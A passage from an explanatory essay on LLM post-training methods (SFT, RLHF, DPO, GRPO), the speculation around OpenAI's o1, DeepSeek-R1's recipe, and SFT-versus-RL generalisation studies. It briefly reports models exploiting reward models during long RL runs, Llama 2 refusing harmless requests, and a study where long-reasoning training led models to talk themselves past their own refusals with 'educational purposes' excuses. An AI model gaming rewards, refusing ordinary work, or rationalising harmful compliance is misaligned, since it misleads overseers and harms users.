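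| SFT, then RL | 75.5 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 58.8 |
| The same, with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

The answer "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. With the ordinary prompt, SFT barely increased the share of answers that were both true and informative, while RL nearly tripled it. This is the paper's best support for the claim.

But the SFT model could also withhold answers when a sentence in the prompt told it to. Its false answers fell from 48.5% to 14.8%, while its true and informative ones fell by only 6.5 points, so it seems to have encoded some information about which questions it would get wrong. InstructGPT, the version OpenAI preferred, gave more false answers with that instruction than without it. Other models scored the answers. Many TruthfulQA questions are about popular misconceptions, so a high score may partly reflect learning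 to avoid myths.

### What Goldberg counted as reinforcement learning

Many researchers use "RL" to mean a particular family of algorithms, such as PPO, but Goldberg said he would count any method that uses an external scoring function as RL, "regardless of its mechanics". His argument therefore gives no reason to choose PPO over a simpler method.

Counterexamples are hard to find with a definition this broad. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with SFT, but some of its examples were model outputs that raters had scored highly, so by Goldberg's definition it had been through a kind of RL. One could even say the same of *R-Tuning*, because someone checks the model's own answers before the SFT begins. The remaining claim, that trainers need feedback on the model's own outputs, is plausible and useful, but it's much weaker than what an engineer would probably understand by "you need RL".

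### Llama 2

Meta gave the most detailed account from inside a company. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote that many of the team had at first preferred supervised data, because an example answer carries more information than a comparison. RL had a reputation for instability and seemed "somewhat shadowy" to language researchers. They changed their minds and reported that RL was highly effective, especially given the money and time it took.

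The team stopped collecting example answers at 27,540 and went on to collect 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every example. They had checked 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those people had written, so paying for more writing made little sense. They also argued that SFT copies annotators' bad answers along with their good ones, and that it limits the model to what the best annotator can write. Comparisons can help a model get past that limit because people can judge answers they couldn't have written themselves.

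But most of what Meta called RL was close to SFT. The team used only rejection sampling until the fourth of its five RLHF versions, and added PPO after that. In rejection sampling, the largest model generated several answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned on the one the reward model scored highest. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* (2023), Nathan Lambert, then an RLHF researcher at Hugging Face, noted that Meta's paper didn't give the loss function for rejection sampling and concluded that it was almost certainly the ordinary next-token loss.

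Meta also addressed a weakness in the third premise. It started each reward model from a version of the chat model, so that both contained the same information. The team warned that otherwise a reward model might score invented facts highly because it couldn't detect them.

The account is credible, since the team reported changing its mind and explained why. But it doesn't include a run in which Meta spent the comparison budget on better example answers. Lambert first estimated that budget at $20 million, then revised it to about $8 million, which would have paid for many example answers. RLHF may also have had drawbacks. Users complained that the chat model refused harmless requests, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise, and Lambert reported a popular theory that Meta had applied RLHF for too long. Touvron and colleagues found that false refusals rose as they added more safety data, so the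 choice of data may have mattered at least as much as the amount of RLHF.

### Three papers from May 2023

Within two weeks in May 2023, three academic and industry groups published results relevant to the claim. The best-known paper is *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RL. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the other 250 by hand. Human raters then compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. The raters judged the model's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

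In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little fine-tuning to learn the right style. Touvron and colleagues cited LIMA approvingly, because they had also got better results after replacing millions of third-party examples with far fewer, better ones. They still went on to use RLHF.

The 43% figure for LIMA against GPT-4 includes ties. People preferred LIMA's answer 18% of the time, rated the two equal 25% of the time, and preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The systems also had different base models, so the results can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of pretraining. A cleaner experiment would have also trained LIMA's base model with RLHF. Raters also chose the answer they preferred, usually without checking whether it was true.

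That last weakness turned out to be serious. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy, and automatic tests of knowledge and skill showed little or no progress towards ChatGPT's performance, except on tasks that the training data covered well.

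Schulman and Goldberg had both predicted this kind of trouble, because ChatGPT's answers contain facts that a smaller model lacks. In one result that closely fits their prediction, the 13-billion-parameter model's score on a set of factual questions fell from 20% before fine-tuning to 15% after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. Training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions raised the score to 27%, close to ChatGPT's own 31%. The drop could also have come from learning a chatty format that suits the test badly. Gudibande and colleagues didn't try RL on the same models, and they blamed the remaining gap mainly on weaker base models. The paper is evidence against imitation as a cheap way to match ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that RL would have done better.

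The third paper went after the algorithm. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model and without RL in the narrow sense. They started from the objective OpenAI had used, a reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. For any reward r, the model that does best on this objective satisfies

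r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

When one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the last term cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO):

−log σ( β log [π(y_preferred|x) / π_ref(y_preferred|x)] − β log [π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] )

Training now adjusts the chatbot itself, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This method is about as simple to run as SFT, but it still uses negative feedback, the advantage Goldberg had seen in RL.

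Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When the models summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. These were small models on narrow tasks, and a judge that compares summaries may overlook factual errors. PPO might also beat DPO if it were better tuned. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found PPO ahead by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data made a bigger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Schulman had similarly said on the podcast that data quality often matters more than algorithmic details.

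### The recipes of 2024

In July 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* described Meta's next recipe, which it used for models with up to 405 billion parameters and which no longer included PPO. In each of six rounds of post-training, people compared answers from the latest models, a reward model chose the best of typically 10 to 30 new answers to each prompt, and the team applied SFT and then DPO. Meta said it had tried PPO, but that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions. It didn't publish the comparison, so outsiders had to take this on trust, as they had taken Meta's earlier praise of RL.

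The Llama 3 team also put the answer to Goldberg's first premise into practice. They took passages from the pretraining data, had the model write questions about them, and sampled several answers to each question. The model then checked those answers against the passages. When it kept giving confident wrong answers, the team generated a refusal to use as training data. Their stated principle was that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add new facts. This approach is consistent with Schulman's diagnosis but addresses the problem without PPO.

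By the end of 2024, the claim that a good chatbot needs PPO no longer held. Experiments supported the warning about training on unfamiliar answers, and Meta applied it in its recipe. Feedback on a model's own answers also remained standard practice, but neither OpenAI nor Meta published the run needed to show it was essential, a comparison in which the same money and effort went into example answers instead. In November 2024, Tülu 3, an open research project from the Allen Institute for AI, disclosed a recipe of SFT, then DPO, and finally RLVR, in which a program checks the answers.

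## How outsiders guessed at OpenAI's o1, and what DeepSeek-R1 showed

OpenAI had already used something like Tülu 3's final stage to train o1, its first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024. o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, but OpenAI didn't publish the training method. From late 2023, outsiders tried to work out the method from leaks, a short announcement and staff remarks. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a training recipe for R1, which scored similarly to o1.

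### The clues

In November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that some people at the company saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough because it could solve school-level mathematics problems. The story relied on anonymous sources and didn't explain the method, so readers looked for clues in the name. In reinforcement learning, Q usually stands for the expected reward from an action, and A* is a classic search algorithm. Many people concluded that OpenAI had combined a language model with search.

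Buck Shlegeris counts o1's ten months of secrecy from these reports, so he assumes that Q* was an early form of o1. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't say so when it announced o1. OpenAI wrote that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought in a "highly data-efficient" way. It also reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and change its approach when stuck.

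The announcement's best-known chart showed o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. One panel showed accuracy rising with the computation used in training, and the other showed it rising with the computation used while answering, known as test-time compute. OpenAI didn't explain how it had varied test-time compute. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but showed users only summaries.

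Noam Brown, an o1 researcher known for building poker programs, had written that he and others hadn't known "how much of a difference scaling up search would make", which encouraged people to look for a search algorithm. But two other staff remarks fit a much simpler method. Brown also said that o1 had developed its problem-solving habits without the team building them in, and a colleague said in an OpenAI video that RL on the model's own chains of thought could work better than training on human-written ones.

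### Four hypotheses

The most careful attempt to sort through the clues was *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a lecture Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter gave in late 2024. They listed their sources as discussions with experts, the published literature and "rumors from social media". They assumed that o1 was a single model writing one continuous chain of thought, and that OpenAI had trained it on problems with checkable answers. They described four ways to train such a model. The multiplication 17 × 24 can illustrate all four, with 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 as the steps that add up to 408.

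The simplest is guess and check. The model writes many chains of thought, a program discards those that don't end in 408, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest, then repeat the process with the improved model. This is Llama 2's rejection sampling with a program in place of the reward model. Rush and Ritter noted that it was easy to scale and had worked in earlier research, but they saw no evidence that it taught a model to plan or correct itself.

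With process rewards, a second model scores each step. If the first model writes 17 × 4 = 58, that line gets a low score whatever comes next. Developers can train the scorer without human labels by having the first model finish the same partial solution many times. If seven in ten attempts reach the correct answer, 408, when they start just before a line, but only one in ten do when they start just after it, the line is probably a mistake. Earlier experiments had found these scores useful. Rush and Ritter doubted that they were enough for planning, and o1 would also have needed to combine the solver and the scorer in one chain of thought.

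The search hypothesis drew on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and other board games by playing against itself. A search algorithm explores a tree of possible next steps, the developers train the model on what it finds, and the better model then guides a better search. One common algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, chooses which step to explore by the highest value of

w/n + α √(ln N / n)

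Here n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the step, w is the number of those tries that led to a right answer, and N is the number of times it has visited the point where the steps branch. If one step has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and another in 1 of 2, with α = 1, their values are 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the algorithm explores the less-tested step next. Search had produced famous results in games, but it is complicated and must keep many partial solutions in memory. Rush and Ritter also listed "OpenAI comments / rumors" as evidence against search.

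The last hypothesis, learning to correct, was that OpenAI trained o1 on failed solutions followed by their corrections, such as "17 × 4 = 58. Wait, 4 × 17 is 68." Developers can also write out a complete tree search as one text, including the dead ends, so that a single model learns to search as it writes. This hypothesis would explain why o1's published reasoning contains remarks like "Wait, actually, this may not help us". But the training is complex, there was little evidence that it worked, and a model may learn to ignore the mistake and just produce the right answer.

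The public clues weren't enough to tell which of the four methods OpenAI had used. Each could produce a model that writes long chains of thought and sometimes changes course, and a developer could combine several.

### Replication attempts

Research groups began to build on these guesses before anyone outside OpenAI knew which was right. In October 2024, the first *O1 Replication Journey* report, from a team led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposed "journey learning", in which a model trains on the whole path to a solution, including wrong turns. This is close to learning to correct. With only 327 training examples, journey learning beat ordinary fine-tuning on direct solutions by more than 8 points on a mathematics benchmark. The result was useful evidence about training data, but it was little evidence of how o1 was trained, because OpenAI could have obtained similar behaviour in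 other ways.

In its second report, a month later, the team described fine-tuning an existing model on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from o1. The resulting model scored higher on the AIME than o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released first. The team warned against relying on this shortcut. A group can match a model's scores by copying its answers without learning how its developer trained it.

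In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1. Its four components were a good starting model, a reward, search and learning, and the researchers described existing open projects as parts or variants of this framework. The framework helps to organise research, but almost any successful method would have fitted it, so readers could learn little from it about which method OpenAI had used.

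### Lambert's change of mind

Nathan Lambert, who had analysed Llama 2 and then worked on Tülu 3, first thought that o1 was trained with process rewards and ran a shallow search while answering. He reversed this view in early December 2024, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). After watching Rush's lecture, he set out to explain o1 using only large-scale RL on final answers.

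The chart was the main obstacle, because its second panel seemed to show that OpenAI could control how much computation o1 used on an answer, as a search algorithm would allow. Lambert suggested that OpenAI could have produced the same curve by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length, and plotting the accuracy of each group. The lengths would have varied without OpenAI controlling them. He credited the idea to two other people and had no evidence that OpenAI had done this.

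He did have some evidence from training. When his team ran Tülu 3's final RL stage for longer than was useful, the model began to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. The training rewarded only the outcome, and outsiders could run it themselves, yet it produced one of the behaviors that had made search look necessary.

Lambert still filled gaps with guesses. He wrote, without giving a source, that OpenAI "uses extensive LLM-as-a-judge feedback" on intermediate reasoning, meaning that another model finds where a chain of thought went wrong and suggests a next step. By using the word "psyop", he also accused OpenAI of deliberately misleading people, but his only evidence was the company's hints and general style of communication.

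A reader's comment under the post shows how such guesses spread. The reader had believed OpenAI's statement that o1 was a single model, and concluded that it didn't search while answering. Lambert's earlier posts then persuaded him that it might. Lambert had also tried to take OpenAI's statements at face value, but had concluded that o1 did search.

People at rival labs may have been guessing too. Shlegeris heard a story that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals knew about RL on chains of thought. If it is true, outsiders had no shared industry knowledge to pick up. But the secret didn't last long. By the time Lambert wrote his post, he could list several competing reasoning models, including an early version of R1.

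### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In its abstract, DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model's reasoning as comparable to that of the December 2024 version of o1. A longer version of the report by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describes the training in detail.

The team first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. At each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program gave points for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The team did not use a model to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long RL runs.

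The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average score of the group of answers to a question, as in the earlier RL example with 17 × 24, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If answer i gets reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

In that example, three of the eight answers were right, and a right answer scored 0.625 above the average. Dividing that by the standard deviation, 0.484, gives an advantage of 1.29. If every answer earns DeepSeek's points for the markers, the advantage doesn't change, because each score and the average rise by the same amount. The table adds a harder and an easier question.

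| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard question. It also limits how far one batch can change the model, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which the team replaced every 400 steps. PPO, the older algorithm, needs a second large model to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was that it needed fewer computing resources and was easier to run.

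Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "but" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at general tasks, so the team built R1 in four further stages:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought. Most of these began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which people and another DeepSeek model then rewrote.
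2. They applied RL again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer many more questions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. They then fine-tuned the base model afresh on all of them.
4. They ran a final round of RL, with checked answers for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them.

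The table gives the scores after each stage. Codeforces is a programming contest site, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to judge answers to everyday requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
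| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |
| o1, December 2024 version | 79.2% | 2,061 | not given |

DeepSeek used OpenAI's own figures for o1 because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, and o1 solved 80%. The exam took place after R1's training, so R1 hadn't simply memorised old test questions.

The third stage makes it less clear that R1's reasoning needed RL. The model from that stage had been trained only with SFT, yet it scored slightly higher on the AIME than R1-Zero. But an RL-trained model had written most of its examples. DeepSeek also tried both methods on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which scored 72.6% on the AIME after SFT on the same 800,000 examples and 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of its own RL. One model had to find the good solutions first, but others could then learn them by imitation.

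### Failed attempts with process rewards and search

DeepSeek had also tried two of the methods that outsiders suspected OpenAI of using. One was process rewards, and Guo and colleagues reported three difficulties with them. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning, it was hard to judge whether a step was right, and the model learned to exploit the scorer. They concluded that process rewards could help choose among finished answers but weren't worth the extra computation in large-scale RL.

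Tree search had too many possible texts to explore, because their number grows exponentially with length, whereas a chess position allows only a limited number of moves. The team capped how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but this could leave it stuck on a mediocre solution. The search also needed a model to estimate the value of each partial answer, and the team couldn't train one good enough to keep improving the results.

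These admissions were unusually useful because companies rarely publish what didn't work. But the team gave no scores for either attempt and didn't say how much tuning it had done. It added that the methods might still work despite these failures. Another lab with a better scorer, or more patience, might have succeeded.

### What R1 settled

R1 showed that a developer could roughly match o1 in mathematics and programming contests without process rewards or tree search. The claim that a reasoning model needs either was therefore wrong, at least for problems with checkable answers and for a base model as strong as DeepSeek's.

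The strength of the base model mattered a lot. DeepSeek's early RL runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. An outsider who had tried the right recipe on a small model in 2024 could easily have concluded that the recipe didn't work and that OpenAI must have been doing something cleverer.

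R1 didn't show that OpenAI had used the same training method. Two labs can reach the same score with different methods, and OpenAI could have used process rewards or search in training and still ended up with a single model that writes one chain of thought. The best evidence that the methods overlapped came from Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, who wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He didn't say which ones. Lambert's revised guess now looks much better than his first, but R1 supports it only by showing that a simple method was enough.

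### Peer review in *Nature*

In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models, and that it suspected DeepSeek. If R1 had learned to reason by copying o1, its success would be much weaker evidence of what RL can do.

*Nature* published the work in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek toned down language that described the model as a person and added details about its training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments. The paper still calls a passage in which R1-Zero reworks a problem an "aha moment".

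In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek says that it pretrained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such material in the final phase of pretraining. The pretraining data ended in July 2024, two months before o1's release, so if that date is right, the OpenAI text couldn't have included o1's reasoning.

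DeepSeek also applied about 10,000 steps of RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was public. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. This is good evidence that RL can improve reasoning without examples from o1. The model may still have learned from worked solutions by older models, however, and its score was far below R1's. Whether the RL added new abilities or brought out ones that the base model already had is a separate dispute.

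The longer version of the report also puts the cost of the work at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1. This total excludes the base model and the earlier experiments. Repeating the R1-Zero run alone would take 512 GPUs for more than eight days.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, called its publication "a very welcome precedent". According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". But the *Nature* paper promises the public only samples of the SFT and RL data that DeepSeek gave the reviewers as an attachment. The longer version of the report says the data is also publicly available, but has "xxx" in place of the web address.

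## The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

A group of mostly academic researchers published *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, and the title became a slogan. The paper examined how well supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each prepare a model for a task that differs a little from its training. This argument was about whether a model learns something it can use elsewhere, while the earlier one about RLHF was mostly about whether a chatbot's answers were good.

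### A card game and a walk through the city

The first task was a card game in which the model got four playing cards and had to write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the new rule. Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. Under the training rule, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 is a right answer. Under the test rule the king is worth 13, and (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 works instead. A model can adapt to the new rule if it has learned to do the arithmetic, but not if it has learned to write 10 whenever it sees a king.

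In the second task, the model followed written directions through a city. During training it expressed turns as compass directions ("north", "southeast"), and in the test it had to use relative directions ("left", "slightly right"). Both tasks had one version with images and one with text descriptions.

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open-weight model from Meta that accepts images as well as text. They first used SFT to teach it the right answer format, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using equal computation. In the RL runs, a program checked each answer, reported mistakes and let the model try again. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, as the percentage of card games won or individual navigation steps chosen correctly.

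| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved performance every time, while SFT consistently reduced it. The same thing happened when the rules stayed the same and the pictures changed. For example, training on New York streets with RL raised accuracy on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

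This was a fairer comparison than OpenAI's with InstructGPT, where RL got far more compute than SFT. But the results are more modest than the slogan. The RL model still lost 85% of the text card games under the new rule. RL failed completely without SFT first, because the base model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to score. RL also couldn't rescue a model that had already had far too much SFT. With ten attempts per game, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 6 points, but with one attempt it improved accuracy by only half a point.

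The SFT examples contained only perfect answers, so the data might have caused the memorising. Chu and colleagues tested this by adding examples that contained mistakes and the program's comments on them. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the memorising came from "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one alternative dataset in the text version of one game, and most later work disputes it.

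### Weak and strong starting models

Two projects made it harder to believe that SFT was useless for reasoning. In s1, an early example from 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used SFT on just 1,000 examples of long reasoning. LIMO used 817. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can bring out strong reasoning. The LIMO team also reported large gains on benchmarks unlike its training data, and said this challenged the idea that SFT leads to memorisation.

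Chu's group had used only one model. In December 2025, Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the methods on four of Alibaba's vision-language models, which take both images and text. They drew the SFT and RL data from the same collection of questions, and used two RL algorithms, GRPO and a variant called DAPO. These are the average scores on four benchmarks of mathematics with pictures, in percent:

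| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SFT did better on the two weakest models and RL on the strongest. This is probably because, as in the 17 × 24 example, GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a question is wrong. SFT gives a weak model right answers it couldn't have found by itself. A researcher who tests only a strong model, or only a weak one, will get a result that seems more general than it is.

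Yu and colleagues also report that SFT on 2,000 samples matched or beat RL on 20,000. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each SFT sample includes a full worked solution, while RL needs only the question and the final answer. A Qwen model with 7 or 32 billion parameters wrote the solutions, so the smallest model got help from much larger ones only in the SFT runs.

SFT also needs a reasonably capable model. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Qwen3 base models, with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics examples. The largest improved across many subjects, while the smallest barely improved or got worse. On one number theory problem, the smallest model found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space, imitating careful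 checking without doing any. These results fit Yu's table, where SFT beat RL on the 2-billion-parameter model but raised its score by less than 3 points.

### Longer training and longer reasoning

Ren and colleagues focused mainly on how long earlier experiments had trained. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long chains of thought, and tested it on other subjects during training. After 20 updates, its score on a programming benchmark had dropped from 37.5% to 15.5%. It rose to 42.0% after 80 updates, one full pass through the data, and to 54.5% after 640. On a test of following instructions, its score fell from 64.2% to 35.6%, then rose to 58.2% and 68.4% at the same points.

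Someone who stopped after one pass would have concluded that SFT on mathematics makes a model worse at following instructions, and at least one well-known earlier comparison had trained for about that long. The same dip and recovery appeared with three random seeds, with programming problems in place of mathematics, and, less cleanly, in models from other companies. Training can also go on too long. Over sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate, scores fell again across most subjects, including mathematics.

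The content of the examples mattered as much as the amount of training. The next table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's scores, in percent, after eight passes over different sets of about 20,000 examples. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | Programming | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
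| The same answers without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 69.1 |
| The same questions with human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 59.0 |
| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 65.4 |

The last row bears directly on Chu's result because the number game, Countdown, is nearly the same as Chu's card game. In both, the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Chu's examples contained only the final equation, and SFT on them made the model worse at a slightly different version of the same game. Ren's examples also contained the search for the equation, including false starts and checks, and SFT on them nearly tripled the model's score in a mathematics competition. The two groups used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that Chu's SFT model failed partly because its training examples didn't include the steps for working out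 an answer.

Training on long mathematical reasoning also had an unwelcome effect outside mathematics. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 harmful requests and found that this training made them much more likely to comply. Training on the same answers without the reasoning had a much smaller effect. After training with the reasoning, the model would begin with a warning, offer a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then help. A simple text search found this kind of justification in 67% of its responses, compared with 31% after training without the reasoning and 6% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past any obstacle, and treated its own refusal as another obstacle. This is only a hypothesis, but the comparison behind it is good because the two training sets differed only in the reasoning.

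### More answers to each question

Hou and colleagues looked at a different imbalance, in the number of answers per question. The model writes many in a typical RL run but is trained on only one in a typical SFT run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, such as science exams, planning problems and Chinese-language questions. RL, with eight answers per question, raised the average score from 33.8% to 43.8%.

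For SFT, they varied both the number of answers and their source. Some answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others came from the 7-billion-parameter model they had just trained with RL. The average scores after SFT were:

| Source of the answers | One correct answer per question | As many answers as in the RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
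| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With enough answers from the RL-trained model, SFT matched RL. Hou and colleagues say that the mixture in the last row generalises better than RL, but its 0.6-point lead is about one standard error, and they didn't repeat the training runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6% and RL scored 42.5%. It is safer to read both results as ties.

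About 98,600 of the 138,000 answers in the right-hand column were wrong. Training on only the correct ones brought SFT's results close to RL's, and adding the wrong ones made them match. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps.

They argue that more data helps because it covers more ways of solving a problem. They had another model label the methods in each answer, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, which produced a list of 138. The RL run covered 137 of them, while the SFT set covered 101 with one answer per question and 132 with eight. When they removed answers that used rare methods from the training data, the resulting model used those methods successfully in 40 MMLU-Pro answers, down from 108. So the rare examples affected how the model solved problems. But this test only counts uses of rare methods, so it doesn't show how much of the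 overall improvement came from them.

They also prove a result about a tiny one-layer model trained for a single step. Suppose each question has K valid methods, one common and the rest rare. RL gives the same reward for any right answer, so the model learns all K about equally. SFT copies the proportions in its examples. The SFT model handles a method reliably if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the examples, but at most half the time if its share is 1/K or less. For K = 100, those shares are about 22% and 1%. Since the shares must add up to 100%, no more than four methods can reach 22% at once. The theorem therefore explains SFT's trouble with rare methods better than it explains how a larger dataset fixes it.

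A second possible advantage of RL is that, with GRPO, the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right, so training concentrates on those of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to give SFT the same advantage by filtering its data. Hou's results lend this some support. When Hou dropped the questions that the model had never solved during RL, SFT generalised better with a third fewer examples.

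It's less clear whether new examples are better than repeated ones. Hou and colleagues found that, with the same amount of compute, more passes over fewer answers gave worse results. Ren and colleagues found the opposite. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave an AIME score of 61.7%, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. Perhaps long reasoning from another model takes several passes to learn, while answers from a model's own RL-trained descendant are close to what it already writes. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

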